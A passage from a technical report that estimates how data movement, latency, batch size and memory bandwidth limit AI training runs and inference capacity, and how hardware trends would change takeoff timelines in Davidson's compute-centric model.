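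The limit in the hand calculation depends on the fourth power of network bandwidth $w$, so a twofold error in $w$ changes the limit by a factor of 16. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph claim accuracy only to within an order of magnitude or two.

### The size that latency rules out

A developer willing to accept low utilization can go past $2 \times 10^{28}$ by buying more chips. But some parts of training have to happen in order, because each block needs the output of the one before it and each step needs the parameters from the previous step. More chips don't shorten the delays in that sequence.

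Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured the shortest time an A100 took for any matrix multiplication, however small, with Nvidia's standard software. It was about 4.5 microseconds. They doubled this to allow for communication between chips, which gives 9 microseconds per multiplication. Each block has two multiplications on the way forward through the model and at least two in sequence on the way back, so a step with 100 blocks takes at least

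$$4 \times 100 \times 9\ \mu\text{s} = 3.6\ \text{milliseconds}$$

Ninety days contain 7.8 million seconds, enough for 2.16 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can see at most $8.6 \times 10^{15}$ tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, it can have $4.3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, and the run takes

$$6 \times (4.3 \times 10^{14}) \times (8.6 \times 10^{15}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{31}\ \text{FLOP}$$

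Chips would sit idle for much of such a run. A schedule that keeps the whole pipeline busy takes three times as long per step, so the model can have only a third as many parameters and the run can use only a ninth as much compute. Latency therefore starts to reduce utilization at around $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, even with unlimited bandwidth.

These delays hardly matter at present. In Falcon-180B's training, a typical multiplication on one chip took about a millisecond, more than 200 times the 4.5-microsecond minimum. The 9 microseconds may be somewhat pessimistic. Davies and colleagues, in their study of inference, assumed 1.5 microseconds for a synchronization among many chips. Adding that to the minimum multiplication time gives 6 microseconds, which raises the limit to $5 \times 10^{31}$.

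### Larger batches

Both limits grow with the square of the batch size, but a larger batch is useful only up to a point. It gives a more precise gradient, and eventually the gradient is precise enough that more text hardly improves it. An approximation from OpenAI researchers in 2018 puts the improvement from one step at

$$\Delta = \frac{\Delta_{\max}}{1 + b_{\text{noise}}/b}$$

The noise scale $b_{\text{noise}}$ is the critical batch size, at which a step achieves half the maximum improvement. Doubling the batch from there raises this to two thirds, so training takes 25% fewer steps but 50% more compute.

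Better models can use larger batches, since it takes more text to detect their remaining errors. From this, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. The simulation therefore uses about 27 million tokens per batch at $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. It also makes the model deeper at roughly the same rate. The two changes nearly cancel, so the hand calculation can keep 4 million tokens per batch and 100 blocks throughout.

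Other evidence suggests that batches can grow faster. DeepSeek researchers found that the best batch size grew with about the cube root of compute, which would move the first limit to $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought this rather optimistic. A few days before they published, Zhang and colleagues reported that the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. According to Epoch AI, this law moves the limit to about $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same law, with a slightly larger coefficient, to choose batch sizes for runs of up to 152 billion tokens.

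The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, has also changed. In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubted that methods using information about how gradients change would ever be practical for the largest runs, but said these methods might greatly increase the critical batch size. Newer optimizers such as SOAP and Muon go partway toward such methods by treating each weight matrix as a whole, while the standard AdamW adjusts every parameter separately.

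In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested the SOAP and Muon optimizers at Nvidia on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Both still learned efficiently from each token with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Zhang's law gives a critical batch of only 8 to 13 million tokens for runs of 1 to 3 trillion tokens, the length of Nvidia's.

A batch of 100 million is nearly four times what the simulation assumes at $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, so it would raise that limit about 14-fold, to roughly $3 \times 10^{29}$. The new optimizers need access to complete matrices, which adds communication when the matrices are split across chips. Khona and colleagues wrote new software to hide most of this communication. Nvidia's largest test model also had less than a hundredth of the 12 trillion parameters in the baseline calculation. Still, the result is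 strong evidence that the 2024 baseline was too cautious.

### Depth, sparsity and longer runs

Halving the number of blocks would raise both limits fourfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would hurt a model, so they fitted a curve to the models in the Chinchilla study and found that the number of layers grew with the number of parameters to the power 0.27. That curve predicts 120 layers for a model the size of Llama 3 405B, which has 126, so Meta, at least, had not moved to shallower models by 2024. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* assumes 250 layers for a model with 10 trillion parameters. At that depth, the latency limit would be about $3.6 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP.

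Sparsity has increased a lot. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed a factor of 8 for GPT-4, so each token used an eighth of the parameters. Nvidia's 72-billion-parameter test model has 512 experts and sends each token to six of them, plus one that all tokens share. If the batch stayed the same size, both limits would fall in proportion to sparsity, because each expert would receive fewer tokens. If the batch grows with the square root of sparsity, the larger batch cancels the effect of sparsity in the hand calculation. The simulation assumes this growth and gives a somewhat higher limit for sparse models on H100s, $7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP.

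Khona and colleagues explain why sparse models may tolerate very large batches. With 256 experts and eight per token, each expert receives about 3% of the batch, or about 3 million tokens from a batch of 100 million. Only the parts of the model that every token passes through train on the full batch. However, the simulation assumes one expert per token, so it undercounts the communication needed to send each token to several.

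Developers also often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. This lowers both limits. Meta used about 40 tokens per parameter for Llama 3 405B, and that ratio would halve both limits.

Lengthening the run helps more, since going from three months to a year multiplies both limits by 16, to about $3 \times 10^{29}$ and $3.6 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year and could reach a full year around 2029. Few developers are likely to go beyond that, since their chips and methods would be out of date by the end. Longer training has supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same pace.

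### Faster links and shorter delays

The simulation also tested changes in hardware. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between nearby chips. In two of the cases below, it connects every chip in the cluster.

| H100 cluster | Limit for models without experts | Limit for sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | $7 \times 10^{28}$ |
| All delays cut tenfold | $1 \times 10^{29}$ | $7 \times 10^{28}$ |
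| NVLink between all chips | $4 \times 10^{29}$ | $7 \times 10^{29}$ |
| NVLink everywhere and a tenth of the delay | $5 \times 10^{31}$ | $1 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and a tenth of the delay | $9 \times 10^{31}$ | $6 \times 10^{32}$ |

Each improvement alone achieves little compared with the two together. A tenfold cut in delay is probably about as much as current technology allows, since each delay would then last only a few times as long as fetching data from memory. Such a cut also looks less likely than faster links, because Epoch AI found that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of chip performance.

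Nvidia has increased the number of chips in a tightly linked group from eight in a DGX H100 to 72 in a GB300 rack. Treating a whole rack as one unit in the hand calculation, with the GB300's speed, memory bandwidth and 100 GB/s of links to other racks, raises the bandwidth limit from $1.9 \times 10^{28}$ to $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. Most of this 180-fold increase comes from the group size, which is squared in the formula and so contributes a factor of 81. The ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth between groups gets slightly worse. Latency would then become the tighter limit, at about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP.

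This is probably too generous, because the simulation gives only $4 \times 10^{29}$ for H100s with NVLink everywhere. Even a three-month run of that size would need about 20 million GB300s at full speed, but only 1.5 million existed at the end of 2025. The supply and cost of chips would limit a developer using these racks well before data movement did.

### The training runs of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took almost $10^{27}$ operations to train, according to *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), first published in the *New York Times*. That is about 50 times GPT-4's $2.1 \times 10^{25}$. Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$, as the largest known run before this.

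Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues from GPT-6 Astra's level, developers will reach each limit at roughly these dates.

| Limit for a three-month run | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra | Date at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization falls, H100 baseline | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | 20 | 2028 |
| Utilization falls, NVLink between all H100s | $4 \times 10^{29}$ | 400 | 2030 |
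| Utilization falls, Zhang's batch-size law | $3 \times 10^{30}$ | 3,000 | 2031 |
| Latency rules out the run, baseline | $2.2 \times 10^{31}$ | 22,000 | 2032 |

In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training runs to reach the baseline limit in about three years, so compute has grown nearly as fast as they expected. A single site could come close to the limit on schedule. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have enough capacity for over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, or about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP over three months.

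But the baseline assumes H100 servers and conservative batch sizes, and few developers are likely to use either for their largest runs by 2028, so the later rows are better guides. Those rows assume that developers can afford fivefold growth for several more years, which is doubtful. At 2024 rental prices, $10^{30}$ FLOP on H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars. Data movement would affect takeoff speed only if developers needed runs above these limits and could pay for them.

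### Training across data centers

Google and OpenAI have already trained models across several clusters, and Epoch AI gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as examples. The main reason to do this is to get more electricity. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a single campus could power a run of $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, while a network of sites across the United States could power $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP if the connections between sites were fast enough.

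The formulas suggest that distant sites could share a training run. Suppose two sites 1,000 kilometers apart share a run at the baseline limit of $1.9 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. Each site trains a copy of the model on half the batch, so the sites only need to exchange gradients once per step. A step takes about an eighth of a second, and in that time each site must receive 25 terabytes, as much as the outside links of 2,000 GB300s can carry. If the exchange had to finish in a tenth of the step, it would need as much capacity as the outside links of 20,000 GB300s. That much capacity is expensive over such a distance, but 20,000 chips is a small fraction of a cluster of millions. The signal takes about 5 milliseconds each way, and the exchange needs two one-way trips, which adds 8% to the step.

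For much larger runs, the distance between sites becomes a serious obstacle. At the latency limit, a step takes 3.6 milliseconds, so adding 10 milliseconds of delay between sites would nearly quadruple it. The largest possible run would shrink 14-fold, to about $1.6 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. Spreading a run over several sites can help when power is short, but it increases latency.

### Reinforcement learning

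The data-movement model describes pretraining, in which a language model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The updates still process batches of finished text, so the data-movement model describes them reasonably well. Generating the attempts is different because it usually depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. A chip with better memory could therefore produce far more attempts in three months, even if its arithmetic were only slightly faster.

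Generation is easier to spread over many chips. Each group of chips can hold its own copy of the model and work on separate attempts without exchanging partial results with other groups. The groups only need to receive new parameters occasionally. The limits of $2 \times 10^{28}$ and $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP therefore don't apply to this part of training.

Reinforcement learning has its own sequential limit, though. At 230 tokens per second, the speed Dean expects for early 2027, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes more than seven minutes. If every update has to wait for a fresh set of attempts, 90 days allow only about 18,000 updates, compared with 62 million steps in the pretraining run at the baseline limit. A developer can start new attempts before the latest update is ready, but those attempts then come from a slightly outdated model. Otherwise, using more compute means making more attempts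 per update. The number of useful attempts per update is the reinforcement-learning equivalent of the critical batch size, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's evidence on batch size doesn't cover it.

This complicates the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, whose $10^{27}$ operations cover all its training. If reinforcement learning accounts for a large share, the pretraining run is further below the limits than the table suggests. If post-training takes 95% of training compute, Dean's figure for late 2027, a developer could use $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP to train a model and only $10^{27}$ of that on pretraining.

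## The Inference Performance Index: whether bandwidth and networking have kept pace

Memory and interconnect both limit text generation, and for decades they improved more slowly than arithmetic. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), by Amir Gholami and colleagues, compared server hardware over twenty years. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed grew 3-fold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over the twenty years, arithmetic became about 60,000 times faster, memory about 100 times and interconnect about 30 times.

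Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study implies a narrower gap, with arithmetic speed doubling every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1. The arithmetic rate applies to a fixed number format. Users who switched from 32-bit arithmetic to the 16-bit units that chipmakers designed for AI gained roughly another factor of ten in arithmetic speed, which widened the gap.

### Growth since the H100

Both studies mostly cover chips up to the H100. The pattern is different between the H100 and the GB300, which came about three years later.

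| Per chip | Growth, H100 to GB300 | Doubling time | Doubling time in the older studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic speed | 2.5-fold | 2.2 years | 2.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4-fold | 2.4 years | 4.1 years |
| Memory capacity | 3.6-fold | 1.6 years | about 4 years |
| Bandwidth of fast links | 2-fold | 3 years | about 4 years |

Memory capacity grew fastest and link bandwidth slowest, although 72 chips now share those links instead of 8.

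The trend depends on the starting point, though. From the A100, released in 2020, to the GB300, arithmetic speed doubled every 1.7 years and bandwidth doubled every 2.4 years, so bandwidth per operation halved in five years. The gap widened again in the latest step within Nvidia's Blackwell generation, where Epoch AI lists 4-bit arithmetic as 50% faster in a rack of GB300s than in a rack of GB200s, with the same memory bandwidth.

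The choice of number format can greatly change the comparison. The GB300's 4-bit speed is 7.6 times the H100's 8-bit speed (the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic), but it moves only 2.4 times as many bytes per second. Measured in bytes, bandwidth fell behind by a factor of 3.2. But a 4-bit number takes up half as much space as an 8-bit one, so the GB300 reads 4.8 times as many numbers per second, and the shortfall is only a factor of 1.6.

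Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has recently grown 4.1-fold a year, while their total compute has grown 3.4-fold. Chips like Nvidia's H200 help explain why bandwidth has grown faster. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 43% more bandwidth, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists at 4.8 TB/s.

### Faster memory, faster answers and more answers

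More bandwidth can speed up each answer or let a chip serve more people, but by different amounts. The cube-root rule from Epoch AI's 2025 model of inference economics applies to speed, and a simplified calculation shows how a cube root can arise.

Suppose $n$ chips share a model with $W$ bytes of parameters, and each chip has memory bandwidth $B$. Adding chips shortens the time to read the parameters, but the chips then take longer to combine their results. If they form a square grid and pass messages along its rows and columns, the delay grows with the length of a side, $\sqrt{n}$. The time per token is

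$$t = \frac{W}{nB} + a\sqrt{n}$$

where $a$ depends on network latency and the number of layers. The fastest arrangement has $n = (2W/aB)^{2/3}$ chips, which gives

$$t_{\min} = \frac{3}{2}\,a^{2/3}\left(\frac{2W}{B}\right)^{1/3}$$

At this point, two thirds of the time goes to network latency and one third to reading memory. Doubling memory bandwidth makes each answer 26% faster, while halving network latency makes it 59% faster.

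Doubling the bandwidth also reduces the number of chips at which one copy runs fastest by 37%. Because fewer chips are producing tokens faster, each chip produces twice as many tokens per second. Output per chip therefore rises in proportion to bandwidth, even though the top speed of one copy rises only with the cube root. A forecaster who only needs the number of AI workers can mostly ignore the cube root.

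### How the index works

Epoch AI released its Inference Performance Index on November 9, 2026. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by how much inference they can do, taking account of memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The unit is the GB300-equivalent. In effect, a chip's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{inference capacity per chip on a fixed workload}}{\text{inference capacity per GB300 on the same workload}}$$

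The workloads represent AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index distinguishes between the number of requests a chip serves at once, the speed of each request and the total tokens per second per chip.

Throughput depends heavily on how many requests a system handles at once. Nexithon Technologies cites recent results for Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's successor to the GB300 rack. With five requests at a time, the system produced about 800 tokens per second, or 161 for each request. With 1,536 requests, it produced about 49,000 tokens per second but only 32 for each. The total rose 61-fold on the same hardware, so comparing two chips means little unless both meet the same per-request speed requirement.

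An earlier Epoch AI model, from May 2026, illustrates how such an estimate can work. Epoch AI calculated how long a rack would take to process a batch of $U$ users' prompts and generate $G$ tokens for each of them. As in the roofline model, the slower of arithmetic and data movement sets the pace:

$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{U \times G}{\max\left(\text{total arithmetic time},\; \text{total data-movement time}\right)}$$

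Epoch AI then adjusted its performance model to fit 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a large open model from China. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and each step had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. The 30% figure also reflects time spent moving data between chips, which the performance model doesn't represent separately. These corrections lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

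In the May model, Epoch AI expected inference capacity to grow at the same rate as compute, 3.4-fold a year, for both short and long prompts. Much of the reason is the computation needed to process the prompts. Before the corrections, a GB200 rack reaches its arithmetic limit at about 870 users with 8,000-token prompts and about 130 users with 25,000-token prompts.

Each step an AI agent takes repeats nearly all of the text from the step before, so a chip can reuse the key-value cache for that text and do much less arithmetic on prompts. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, built a benchmark from 393 of their company's own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and put the share of reusable text above 95%. In their runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. With 95% reuse, a chip processes about 11 input tokens for every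 output token, compared with more than 200 without a cache. But it then has to keep the cache for all 88,000 tokens, so the work shifts from arithmetic to memory.

### Where the factor of ten comes from

Nexithon Technologies reports that, by the index, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100. The GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s, so counting 8-bit FLOP/s understates the improvement about tenfold. Counting the GB300's 4-bit speed instead would understate it only about threefold.

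Memory bandwidth per operation can't explain this gap, because it was almost the same for both chips. The size of the interconnected group explains part of it. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack scores 1.9 times as high on the index as a B300 in an 8-chip server, and the two have nearly the same silicon (the GB300 is about 11% faster at 4-bit arithmetic). That leaves a factor of about five for everything else.

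Much of the rest probably comes from memory capacity. Parameters use up memory and bandwidth that could otherwise go to users' caches. Consider a group of chips that reads $R$ bytes per step, of which $W$ are parameters and the rest are caches of $c$ bytes per request. Each chip then produces

$$\text{tokens per second per chip} = \frac{B}{c}\left(1 - \frac{W}{R}\right)$$

The bracket is the share of bandwidth that goes to caches. If parameters take up most of the memory, that share is small.

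Kimi K2.6, the model in Epoch AI's calculations, has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. A request with 128,000 tokens of context needs a cache of about 4.5 GB. The table assumes that every user gets at least 35 tokens per second, Epoch AI's minimum, so each step can take at most 29 milliseconds. It leaves out prompt processing and all communication between chips.

| Chips sharing one copy of the model | Most data read per step | Share of bandwidth spent on caches | Tokens per second per chip | Relative to H100 |
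|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.64 TB | 22% | 160 | 1 |
| 8 GB300s | 1.8 TB | 73% | 1,300 | 7.9 |
| 72 GB300s | 16.5 TB | 97% | 1,700 | 10.6 |

The H100s run out of memory at about 31 users. They use 78% of their bandwidth to reread parameters, while the rack of GB300s uses 3%.

The total of 10.6 breaks down into factors of 2.4 for faster memory, 3.3 for the extra room for caches and 1.3 for sharing one set of parameters among 72 chips. The gain in the index is larger by another factor of 2.4. Faster communication is a likely cause, since the larger group's advantage is 1.9 in the index but only 1.3 in this calculation, which leaves out communication. The GB300's 4-bit arithmetic and shorter delays could explain the rest.

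This also shows how inference capacity can grow faster than FLOP even when bandwidth lags. If the GB300 had its larger memory and 72-chip group but only the H100's bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, it would still produce 4.2 times as many tokens as an H100 in this calculation, well above the 2.5-fold gain in arithmetic. It would read the same number of bytes per second as the H100, but a much larger share of them would be caches.

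### How much depends on the workload

Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference to this result.

| Assumption changed | GB300's advantage over the H100 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.6-fold |
| Model takes up 100 GB instead of 500 GB | 2.8-fold |
| Model takes up 600 GB | 37-fold |
| Each user gets at least 50 tokens per second instead of 35 | 34-fold |
| 16 H100s share the model instead of 8 | 3.8-fold |

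The newer chip's advantage on the small model is close to the ratio of FLOP/s, so a forecaster who counted only operations would make little error. The advantage is much larger for a model that barely fits on eight H100s, because they have almost no memory left for caches. A demanding speed requirement has a similar effect. Eight H100s can read 500 GB of parameters at most 54 times per second, so as the required speed approaches that limit, their output falls towards zero and the newer chip's advantage can become arbitrarily large.

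The last row casts the most doubt on the index's headline number. An operator with many H100s could recover most of the loss by spreading the model over two servers, as long as the links between servers could handle the traffic. Those links run at 50 GB/s per chip, compared with 450 GB/s within a server. The H100's shortfall therefore depends heavily on how well the operator's software handles slow links.

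### Comparison with measured benchmarks

The index relies on modelled capacity, but several groups have measured the same chips running real models. Their results broadly support a large gap between Blackwell and Hopper, the H100's generation.

| Source | Comparison | Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | GB300 and H100 | Capacity per chip | about 25 |
| AA-AgentPerf | GB300 and Hopper | Performance on agent workloads | 20 |
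| AgentX, Qwen3.5 397B | B300 and H100 | Performance per dollar | 12 |
| InferenceX, as Nvidia reports it | GB300 rack and Hopper | Tokens per second per megawatt | up to 50 |

The AA-AgentPerf result comes from *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026). InferenceX, which now includes AgentX, is SemiAnalysis' collection of continuously updated tests. NVIDIA took its figure from an earlier version, and "up to" means it chose the operating point where the gap was widest.

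The AgentX result is closer to the index than it appears in the table. Dividing the index's 25 by the 1.9 for the larger group gives a B300 about 13 times the capacity of an H100. Quilici and colleagues measured 12 times the performance per dollar. If a B300 costs even 10% more to own and run than an H100, their result implies more than 13 times the performance per chip.

The AgentX data also allow a direct check on the role of memory capacity. The B200 and B300 have the same memory bandwidth, but the B300 has about 50% more memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up roughly 800 GB at 4 bits each. According to SemiAnalysis' specifications, an eight-chip server has 1,440 GB with B200s and about 2,140 GB with B300s, so the room left for caches should roughly double, from 640 GB to 1,340 GB. Quilici and colleagues found room for 22 million tokens of cache on the B200s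 and 43 million on the B300s, nearly double.

The B300 server, which has more fast memory, found 91% of the text it needed there while running 384 agents. The B200 server found 73% with only 196 agents and fetched most of the rest from the ordinary processor's slower memory. Even so, Quilici and colleagues describe the two chips' performance per dollar as quite similar, with somewhat higher throughput for the B300. Slower memory evidently compensates for some of the shortage of fast memory, so the calculation above probably overstates the H100's disadvantage.

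A test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius also supports this. According to Nexithon Technologies, they gave one B300 server a shared pool of solid-state storage for its caches. Over eight hours of coding sessions, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour as it did with its fast memory alone, although its FLOP/s and memory bandwidth were unchanged. Without the pool, 60% of its prompt processing repeated earlier work.

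The advantage of large interconnected groups looks less certain. On MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion parameters, Quilici and colleagues found that eight-chip B200 and B300 servers delivered more performance per dollar than the 72-chip racks. The racks cost more, the software that assigns requests to chips could become a bottleneck, and nobody had yet written well-tuned code for spreading this model over many chips. The index's 1.9 is per chip, so both results can be right, but a buyer who cares about performance per dollar might gain nothing from the larger group.

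### Software on the same chips

Software complicates comparisons between hardware generations. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia made the same hardware 2.7 times faster through software alone. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports a further gain of up to 1.6-fold in a later round of MLPerf's inference tests. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* collects cases in which throughput changed but FLOP/s did not, by factors ranging from 1.9 with more bandwidth to 19 with better software.

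Engineers put most of this software effort into new chips. Quilici and colleagues note that developers had not focused on tuning Hopper for Kimi K3, a recent model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and that Hopper ran it poorly. Some of the measured gap between generations therefore exists because developers neglected the older chip. A forecaster could double count software that makes the GB300 faster, as both hardware progress and algorithmic progress.

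### A year of 4.6-fold growth

Nine days after releasing the index, Epoch AI applied it to chip sales. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A forecast with a single stock of compute, such as GATE's, would have understated that year's growth in this capacity by a factor of about 1.8.

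The change in the mix of chips could explain this without any steady improvement in bandwidth. By the index, a GB300 has ten times the inference capacity of an H100 for the same amount of 8-bit compute. Suppose, as a simplification, that the world has only these two kinds of chip and that all new chips are GB300s. If a share $s$ of the compute is already in GB300s at the start, and total compute grows by a factor of $g$, inference capacity grows by

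$$\frac{1 + 9s + 10(g - 1)}{1 + 9s}$$

With $g = 2.6$, capacity grows 4.6-fold if $s$ is 38%. That value of $s$ is plausible, because Epoch AI estimated in its May article that GB200s and GB300s together made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The result depends heavily on when the measured year begins. The same purchases would have produced 6.7-fold growth if GB300s had made up 20% of compute at the start of the year, and 3.5-fold growth if they had made up 60%.

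The boost also fades. If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip were still a GB300, inference capacity would grow 3.0-fold in the second year and 2.7-fold in the third. By then, nearly all the compute would be in GB300s, so capacity could grow only as fast as the number of chips. If capacity instead grew 4.6-fold a year for five years while compute grew 2.6-fold, capacity per unit of compute would rise 17-fold, more than any single hardware change could produce.

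Growth in compute varies from year to year. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than in Li's year. According to Epoch AI, quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When compute grows faster, new chips are added faster, so the mix of chips changes more.

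Later chips would need advantages comparable to the GB300's for inference performance to keep growing faster than arithmetic performance. In the early evidence, the size of Vera Rubin's advantage depends almost entirely on the measure. HardverFokusz.hu reports that it was 95% faster than the GB300 in the MLPerf tests. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) gives Nvidia's own measurement on coding agents, in which Vera Rubin produced up to 30 times as many tokens per second per megawatt.

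A gain near the lower figure seems more likely for a trillion-parameter model at moderate speed. In the calculation above, a GB300 rack uses about 97% of its bandwidth for caches, so more memory or a larger group could add only about 3%. Further gains would have to come from faster memory, faster links, better software or smaller caches. If models were several times larger, or users wanted much faster answers, the GB300 would have less bandwidth left for caches and the next generation could improve on it more.

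## How predicted takeoff speed changes if the assumption fails

Bandwidth fell behind arithmetic for two decades, and then inference capacity outgrew FLOP in the year to late 2026. How much either trend would change takeoff speed depends on how much of the growth in effective compute comes from hardware. This is easy to check with a short calculation in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), which leaves out any help from AI in research and needs only a few growth rates.

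His takeoff model multiplies software, FLOP/\$ and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run. His best guess for the effective FLOP gap is 4 OOMs, from $10^{32}$ FLOP to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to $10^{36}$ for AI that can do all of them, both with 2020 algorithms. Once companies and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth, he expects FLOP/\$ to double every 3 years at first, software every 2.2 years and world spending on AI chips every 3 years. Developers can also use a larger share of the world's chips for one run, roughly tripling that share each year until it has grown by 1 OOM.

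### Slower and faster hardware

If $G$ is the gap in OOMs, $s$ is the part that developers cross by raising the training share, and $h$, $a$ and $m$ are the doubling times of usable FLOP/\$, software and spending, the crossing time is

$$T = \frac{(G - s) \times 3.32}{1/h + 1/a + 1/m} = \frac{(4-1) \times 3.32}{1/3 + 1/2.2 + 1/3} \approx 8.9 \text{ years}$$

The factor of 3.32 converts OOMs to doublings. Davidson rounds his result to about 8 years. The times below come from his arithmetic with other inputs and are not results he published.

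| Growth of usable FLOP/\$ | 2-OOM gap | 4-OOM gap | 6-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 2.3 years | 6.9 years | 11.4 years |
| As Davidson assumes | 3.0 | 8.9 | 14.8 |
| Half as fast | 3.5 | 10.4 | 17.4 |
| None | 4.2 | 12.6 | 21.1 |

Even if hardware stopped improving altogether, takeoff would take less than one and a half times as long. Better hardware supplies only 0.9 of the 4 OOMs gained over the 8.9 years, while software supplies 1.2, the larger training share 1.0 and higher spending 0.9. Without hardware progress, it would take another 3.8 years for software and spending to supply the missing 0.9 OOMs.

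Halving the growth rate is a fairly severe case. Under Epoch AI's older hardware trends, bandwidth per operation halves about every five years. If all training were memory-bound, usable FLOP/\$ would double every seven years, and crossing the gap would take 10.7 years. Large training runs are mostly compute-bound, so the actual loss should be smaller.

Hardware could eventually contribute much more. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that FLOP/\$ doubles about 5.2 times each time cumulative spending on hardware research doubles. If cumulative spending grew by 17% a year, FLOP/\$ would double roughly every nine months. But cumulative spending includes decades of past investment, so its growth rate changes slowly. If annual spending growth rises from about 5% to 17%, FLOP/\$ takes more than ten years to reach its new pace, so a nine-year takeoff would end first.

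More recent growth rates make hardware matter even less. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 update of Davidson's model, uses Epoch AI's estimates that each year spending on the largest run grows 2.5-fold, hardware improves by 35–60% and algorithms become three times as efficient. With 60% hardware improvement, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and crosses a 4-OOM gap in 3.7 years. The crossing would take 4.1 years if hardware progress halved and 4.6 if it stopped.

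That calculation relies on spending growing 2.5-fold a year, which can't last long. According to the update, this growth will become very hard to sustain after about 2030, when a company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for its next data centers. If spending stopped growing and software kept improving at the same pace, the gap would take 5.9 years to cross with hardware progress and 8.4 years without it. A bandwidth shortfall would therefore delay takeoff more once spending had stopped growing.

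### How many chips one run can use

Interconnect affects Davidson's calculation through the training share, the fraction of the world's chips used for one training run. Raising that share tenfold only helps if the chips can work together efficiently, and the *Takeoff speeds report* expects this kind of engineering problem to be much more serious than in the past. It guesses that developers could raise the share tenfold every two years or so, but considers a tenfold rise every four years conceivable, as well as a hundredfold rise in a single year.

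Even if the training share grows by only one OOM every four years, it reaches its limit before a 4-OOM gap is crossed, so the crossing still takes 8.9 years. But if poor links kept developers from raising the share at all, the crossing would take 11.9 years, longer than if usable FLOP/\$ grew half as fast. Crossing a 2-OOM gap would then take 5.9 years instead of 3.0. The fastest takeoffs in the model depend on a sudden increase in the training share, so weak interconnect would affect them most.

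In a milder version, extra chips still help, but speed rises less than proportionally. In a run limited by data movement, eight times as many chips may give only four times the speed. If this rule applied to every chip developers added during takeoff, through higher spending or a larger share, the crossing would take 11.0 years. This estimate is pessimistic because the rule holds the model and batch size fixed, and developers would increase both.

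### A one-time loss of utilization

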